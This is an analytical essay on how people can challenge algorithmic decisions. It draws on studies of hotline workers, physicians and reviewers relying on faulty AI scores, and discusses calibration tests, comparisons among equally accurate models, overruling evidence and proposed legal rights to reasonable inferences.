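A fault in a child-protection system let researchers see whether experienced staff would resist bad scores. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving scores to the workers who answer its child-abuse hotline and decide which calls to investigate. Two models used public records about the family to estimate the chances of a further call and of the authorities removing a child from home. Workers saw a single score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the system marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's permission to drop it.

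The county later discovered that some inputs had been wrong, mainly because database queries had returned zeros where the family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, and they left out cases where the law required an investigation. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

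The workers used their own judgment as well as the wrong scores. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, as the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

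The workers' good judgment mainly led them to investigate families the score had missed. They were less good at protecting families whose scores were too high, who are the ones who would have wanted to contest the decision. Workers investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, and 57% of those the system had marked by mistake. In the lower ranges, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted inflated scores.

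The workers may never have realised that the data were faulty, although this is often cited as evidence that people can catch such faults. They could not see the score's inputs. They listened to the call, looked up the family's records in the county's own system, where the records were correct, and reached a different conclusion. Many had also done the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing workers the inputs might have exposed the fault or discouraged them from looking at the original records.

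The workers avoided relying on an input error by judging the case afresh, which the proposal would forbid a reviewer to do. A surprising conclusion is often the first sign of a mistake in the data, so a reviewer who may not ask whether a family seems dangerous has one less reason to question the many zeros in the record.

### Experiments in which people missed the error

Later experiments have been less encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that people rely too heavily on AI in tasks including medical diagnosis. How much they do so depends on the task, the interface and whether they will have to answer for the result. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were worst.

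In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would notice false data about patients. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were wrong, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's result immediately, yet they generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn that the two groups responded alike. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, which the physicians also failed to notice.

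When physicians act on a false label, the results can make the label look true. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 25 of the 30 "sensitive" patients and to 15 of the 30 others. On average, 18.5 of the first group will recover (25 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.2) and 13.5 of the second (15 × 0.7 + 15 × 0.2). The first group seems to respond better, but only because more of its members got the drug.

Unlike the hotline workers, these physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label and the result, so they could have found the error only by comparing many patients. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to ordinary consultations, but quite a good guide to cases where an official sees only a name and a score.

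Training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect clinicians from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Their diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse when the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased system cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly help.

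### Too little time, too little skill, or no way to tell

Some reviewers could follow a system's reasoning but don't have the time, others lack the training, and some reasoning may be impossible for any human to assess. People say that reviewers "cannot follow" the reasoning in all three situations, but evidence about one can be misleading about another.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The task needed no expertise, since they had the reports in front of them, but time and effort were an obstacle for many. They accepted more wrong figures when correcting a mistake meant extra work. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. This is a problem for the proposal, which relies on reviewers comparing figures with documents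 in this way. Not having to assess the AI's judgment saves reviewers some time, but doesn't ensure that they use it to read the documents.

Reviewers may also find it harder to stay attentive as systems improve. An official who reads 40 randomly chosen files a day would come across two or three wrong judgments a day if there were 6,000 in 100,000 decisions, but only about one a week if there were 500. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that people who overestimate an AI system may reduce their own effort so much that a better system leads to worse results. In the same model, people who judge the system's ability correctly do better as it improves.

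A lack of time is, on its own, a weak reason to bar challenges to the AI's judgment. An agency can hire more reviewers, or reserve full review for the most important decisions, as Colorado's draft rules do.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in a study of skin diseases with nearly 800 participants, the effect of an AI's explanations depended on people's skill. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced doctors' accuracy stayed about the same even when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. But doctors also deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own view. An appeal body could therefore use specialists and have them decide before they see the system's conclusion.

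Showing unskilled reviewers how the model works may not help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people, in which some participants saw how a simple model worked and others saw only its predictions. Those who could see how it worked were worse at noticing when the model made a big mistake, apparently because they had too much to take in.

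The remaining possibility is that nobody could assess the reasoning, however skilled or patient. A model might estimate Marta's chance of repaying from thousands of small regularities in her bank transactions, each almost meaningless alone. An expert could trace every multiplication and still not know whether the total was a good reason to refuse her. Researchers have very little direct evidence about this situation, because they need to know the right answers themselves to score reviewers. The physics problems aren't an example of this, since the specialists found their own mistakes once they looked again.

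The lie-detection experiment comes closer. People who rely on intuition tell lies from truth no better than chance, so the participants had little basis for rejecting a detector that was right 89% of the time. In a case like that, a reviewer who replaces the system's judgment is mostly guessing, so the person who complains loses very little under a rule against doing so. The rule doesn't help the 4,000 people affected by a shared fault, but they would gain little from a reviewer who could only read their files one at a time and guess.

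## Can the judgment be tested without following it?

People can discover that a system misjudges a whole group without following its reasoning or reading 4,000 files one at a time. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can count how often it rained on the days when a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. Marta's lender could check its estimates in the same way. People who think a system has misjudged them could also ask whether an equally good model would reach the same result, bring facts the system didn't have, or demand that its owner justify the inference. The proposal's four grounds include none of these.

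### Comparing estimates with outcomes

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, 85% of the people it gives an 85% chance of repaying should repay. Suppose Marta's lender looks back at 11,000 applications:

| Estimate | Applicants | Average estimate | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–0.80 | 2,000 | 0.77 | Unknown |
| 0.80–0.85 | 3,000 | 0.83 | 83% |
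| 0.85–0.90 | 4,000 | 0.88 | 87% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 2,000 | 0.92 | 93% |

The estimates are good for everyone who got a loan. If Marta really has two car loans, she belongs in the top row, where the lender refused everyone and so learned nothing. Employers have the same problem. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that employers mostly see the performance of people they hired, so a test on past employees may not apply to the kinds of people they used to turn away.

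The lender could fill the gap by approving some applicants below the threshold at random. Suppose it lends to 200 people with two car loans and an estimated repayment probability of 0.76, and 168 of them (84%) repay. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 79% and 89%. The estimate of 0.76 was therefore too low, but the lender can't be sure that the true rate reaches the 0.80 threshold. To be sure of that, it would need about 350 loans with the same repayment rate. At €12,000 each, the 32 defaults among the first 200 could cost it up to €384,000. Releasing defendants at random to test a bail tool would be much harder to justify.

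A clear result would be strong evidence that the lender should have approved Marta by its own standard, even if nobody could explain why the formula underrates people like her. But it would probably come years after she needed the money, and someone would have to think of checking people with two car loans separately. If 100 of 1,000 applicants with an estimate of 0.76 have two car loans and repay 84% of the time, and the other 900 repay about 75% of the time, the overall rate is about 76% and the system looks perfectly calibrated. Marta also belongs to the group of people with fifteen years in one job, and to the much smaller group with both features. As the groups get smaller, there are soon too few past cases to draw any conclusion.

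A calibrated system can also be useless. If 85% of all applicants repay, a lender could give everyone an estimate of 0.85 and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing applicants who will repay from those who won't.

Some decisions have no later outcome to check. No later event will show whether a benefit claimant "can" walk 50 metres, so an agency could only compare the system's answer with experts' opinions. Even a recorded event may need careful definition. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, note that people sometimes return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence, which shouldn't count as reoffending. With the help of sentencing researchers, they wrote a program to apply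 the legal rules, revised it until its labels matched the researchers' own, and used it to label 17,542 releases. RisCanvi predicts what will happen within five years, so Singh and Castillo had to wait until 2024 to learn the results for people released in 2019.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would entitle people to a system that passes tests of this kind. Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to mean that the system should not rely on flawed training data, should meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq suggests this right instead of a general right to a human decision, after considering four possible reasons for the latter, including accuracy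 and the chance to give reasons, and concluding that none of them justifies it.

In *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay for the magazine Psyche, Huq distinguishes complaints that a system misclassified one person from complaints that it fails systematically, and prefers a right to make the second kind. One reason is that people with money and education are more likely to appeal. Some wealthy parents could successfully challenge grades their children deserved, while pupils whose parents never complain would keep their wrong grades. The 2020 article described a right that courts could enforce, but the essay favours mandatory audits or an ombudsman over individual lawsuits. An auditor would ask how often the system is wrong, who bears the mistakes, and whether its designers can justify their choices given the best technology available.

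An audit could help everyone with two car loans, including people who never suspected a mistake. But Marta might be unable to make the auditor examine her group, and a system that passes will still misjudge some people. Industry standards are a weak test if every lender uses similar models trained on similar borrowers. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) interprets Huq as calling for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. That is more demanding than asking for a human. Michigan's investigators made fewer false fraud findings than its computer did alone, but according to Huq's essay, they did little better than a coin flip.

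### A hundred equally good models

Checking whether an equally good model would have decided differently takes much less time. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so the same method and data can produce many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. This is called predictive multiplicity. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that random choices in training, most of all the starting numbers, could make similarly accurate models disagree on as many as half of the cases.

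Freiesleben and colleagues show how to turn this disagreement into a minimum chance of error. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, and 30 would approve Marta while 70 would refuse her. Her true features warrant either an approval or a refusal. If they warrant an approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if they warrant a refusal, 30 are. So for a model picked at random,

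chance of error ≥ min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

Nobody has to know which answer is right, or how any of the models works.

The result holds only if Marta's recorded data is correct, the lender's model is a random draw from the same process as the others, and the lender has no good reason to think its model is better. For example, the bound doesn't apply if the lender chose its model because it did best on people with two car loans. A sample of 100 models also gives only an estimate of the bound, and the estimate tends to be slightly low.

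The 30% is the risk of a mistake that Marta faced before the lender picked a model, and it covers mistakes in either direction. The theorem doesn't show that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If her features warrant a refusal, the 30 models that would approve her are mistaken and the decision she got is correct. A 30–70 split is therefore a good reason to review the decision but not, on its own, to reverse it.

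How much the models disagree also matters. If half of them estimate Marta's chance of repaying at 0.79 and half at 0.81, hers is a close case. If their estimates run from 0.55 to 0.95, the past data provide very little information about people like her, and a person should probably look at her file. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that estimates vary most near the threshold and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

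Agreement among the models would prove less than disagreement. If all 100 refuse Marta, the minimum chance of error falls to zero, but the true chance could still be high. The models all learned from the same records, which include few people with two car loans, so they may all underrate her. Mukundan and colleagues make a similar point about measurements, which may agree only because they share an institution's bias.

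Disagreement may be less common in practice than theory allows. Singh and Castillo built new models from the Catalan data and found that similarly accurate ones agreed much more often than in the worst case they had calculated. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of these models assigns. This resolves disagreements in the prisoner's favour without a reviewer, but the rule becomes more lenient as models are added. If only 1% of models would rate someone low risk, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An audit had already found that RisCanvi missed many people who went on to reoffend. The new models are more accurate, but using the lowest score could undo some of that improvement.

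A disagreement between models' scores does not always affect the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, and seeing the more favourable score made little difference to whether they admitted an applicant. A rejected applicant could have shown that her score was partly arbitrary, but not that it had led to her rejection.

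### The student's drafts

Freiesleben and colleagues also discuss a student whom a professor accuses of cheating. Suppose the accusation rests on software that flagged her essay as written by a chatbot. She produces handwritten notes, dated drafts and a version history showing that she wrote the essay over two weeks. This is overruling evidence, and she can use it without finding any fault in the software.

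Suppose the software flags 100 students' essays, and 90 of those students cheated. Eight of the ten honest students can produce a version history like hers, but only two of the 90 who cheated can. Eight of the ten students who can produce one are therefore honest, so the software is probably wrong about her even though it is right about 90% of the essays it flags. It assessed only the finished text, not the version history.

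Freiesleben and colleagues argue for admitting such evidence on the principle that people should use all the evidence they have. They also offer a theorem that, with perfect models, considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. If every mistake counts equally, this is guaranteed only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 0.80. It lends to 200 people with a 0.82 chance, and 36 default. A new fact then divides them into 100 people at 0.79, whom it would now refuse, and 100 at 0.85. Only 15 borrowers default, but the lender refuses 79 people who would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 36 to 94. It is still slightly better off, because a threshold of 0.80 implies that a bad loan costs it four times as much as refusing a good borrower. More evidence helps the decision maker achieve its own aims, but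 it may not reduce wrong refusals.

Someone also has to weigh the new evidence. In a real case, nobody knows how many cheats could produce a convincing version history, and the software can't take one into account. The student therefore has to explain why the evidence should change the result, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect that this will often become a negotiation. A teacher who knows the student's earlier work may be able to judge. But a student who cheated can ask a chatbot for a set of drafts, or slowly retype an essay it wrote, and an honest student may have kept nothing. The teacher has to decide whom to believe, which is the kind of judgment the proposal tries to avoid.

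*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) would put more of the burden on the decision maker, who would have to be confident enough that a person is not an exception before applying a rule that harms them. More serious harm would require more confidence. The school would probably have to ask for drafts before accusing anyone. This is a right to careful treatment rather than a correct result, so a school that never asked would violate it even if the student had cheated.

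### A right to reasonable inferences

European law makes it much easier to correct the data behind a decision than the conclusions drawn from them, as the rulings on immigration memos and exam scripts showed. Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) proposes a right that covers the conclusions. It would apply to inferences that threaten someone's privacy or reputation, and to important decisions based on predictions or opinions that are hard to verify.

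Before using such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this kind of decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. A lender that predicted repayment from how people click around its website might show that its predictions were reliable but still struggle to explain why clicks are an acceptable basis for refusing a loan.

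Germany had a narrower version of this rule for credit scoring from 2010, though it is no longer in force. Lenders had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data. They could not base a score only on someone's address, and had to tell people if they used the address at all.

After the decision, people could contest the inference and offer more information. If a company wrongly infers that Jessie owns her home, she can prove that she doesn't. If it predicts that Jade will default within five years, she can't prove the prediction false today, but she can argue that it is based on irrelevant or insufficient data. The company would not have to change its decision, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want to preserve its freedom to decide how to evaluate people. This makes the right easier for companies to accept, but Jade could win the argument and still not get the loan.

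Trade secrets and intellectual property law could also limit what companies disclose, and somebody has to define "reasonable". Wachter and Mittelstadt say companies shouldn't assess on their own whether an inference is too invasive, and acknowledge in a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute that standards for reliability, including minimum levels of testing, still have to be set. A general standard might not help Marta, because her lender's calibration table would probably meet it even though the table doesn't cover applicants with estimates below 0.80.

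The EU has since strengthened the right to an explanation more than the duty to justify an inference to the person it affects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a provision of the AI Act that lets people affected by certain high-risk systems ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Marta might learn that the system scored her at 0.76 because of her debts and still have no evidence that 0.76 was a reasonable estimate.

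Mukundan and colleagues propose that an organisation write a "Validity Case" for each claim it relies on, setting out the evidence and the people and settings to which it applies. If the evidence did not support the claim, the organisation might have to limit its use of the system, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions the claim had affected. In one of their examples, a hiring system accurately predicts how long people will stay in a job. An employer who reads a low score as a sign of laziness has gone beyond the evidence, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers. A reviewer could spot this error without knowing how the system made its prediction.

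### What could be added to the four grounds

| Method | Main cost | Whom it helps most | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome testing | Time, and sometimes risky trial loans | Groups with many past cases | Recorded outcomes and whoever defines them |
| Comparing equally good models | Training the extra models | Individuals on whom the models split | Models that may share a fault |
| Overruling evidence | A person's time for each complaint | Individuals with good evidence | The reviewer's judgment |
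| Justifying inferences in advance | A detailed study of each system | Everyone the system assesses | The experts who set and check the standards |

For a small scoring system, comparing models would be the easiest test to add to the proposal. The lender could train 100 versions in advance and run a complaint through all of them, and the reviewer would only have to count the answers. The lender should choose the versions at random before seeing the complaint, because otherwise it could pick ones that agree with it. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more demanding if every version also had to meet strict standards of fairness and accountability. For a large language model, training even one more version would be far too expensive for most lenders. They could run the complaint through several companies' models instead, but those are not random draws from one process,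 so the 30% calculation would not apply.

Outcome testing by group would also take little work where the records already exist, and a regulator could publish the results for everyone to use. Overruling evidence fits the proposal worst because the reviewer has to make a judgment, but it is the only one of the four methods designed to use information that a person has and the system lacks.

Comparing the models costs less than reviewing a case, so a lender could use the comparison to decide who gets a review. For example, a person could consider new evidence whenever at least 20 of the 100 models disagree with the decision. This would help Marta if the models split 30–70. It would not help Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, because all 100 models would receive the same information about his diet and none about his blood disorder, so they would probably agree.
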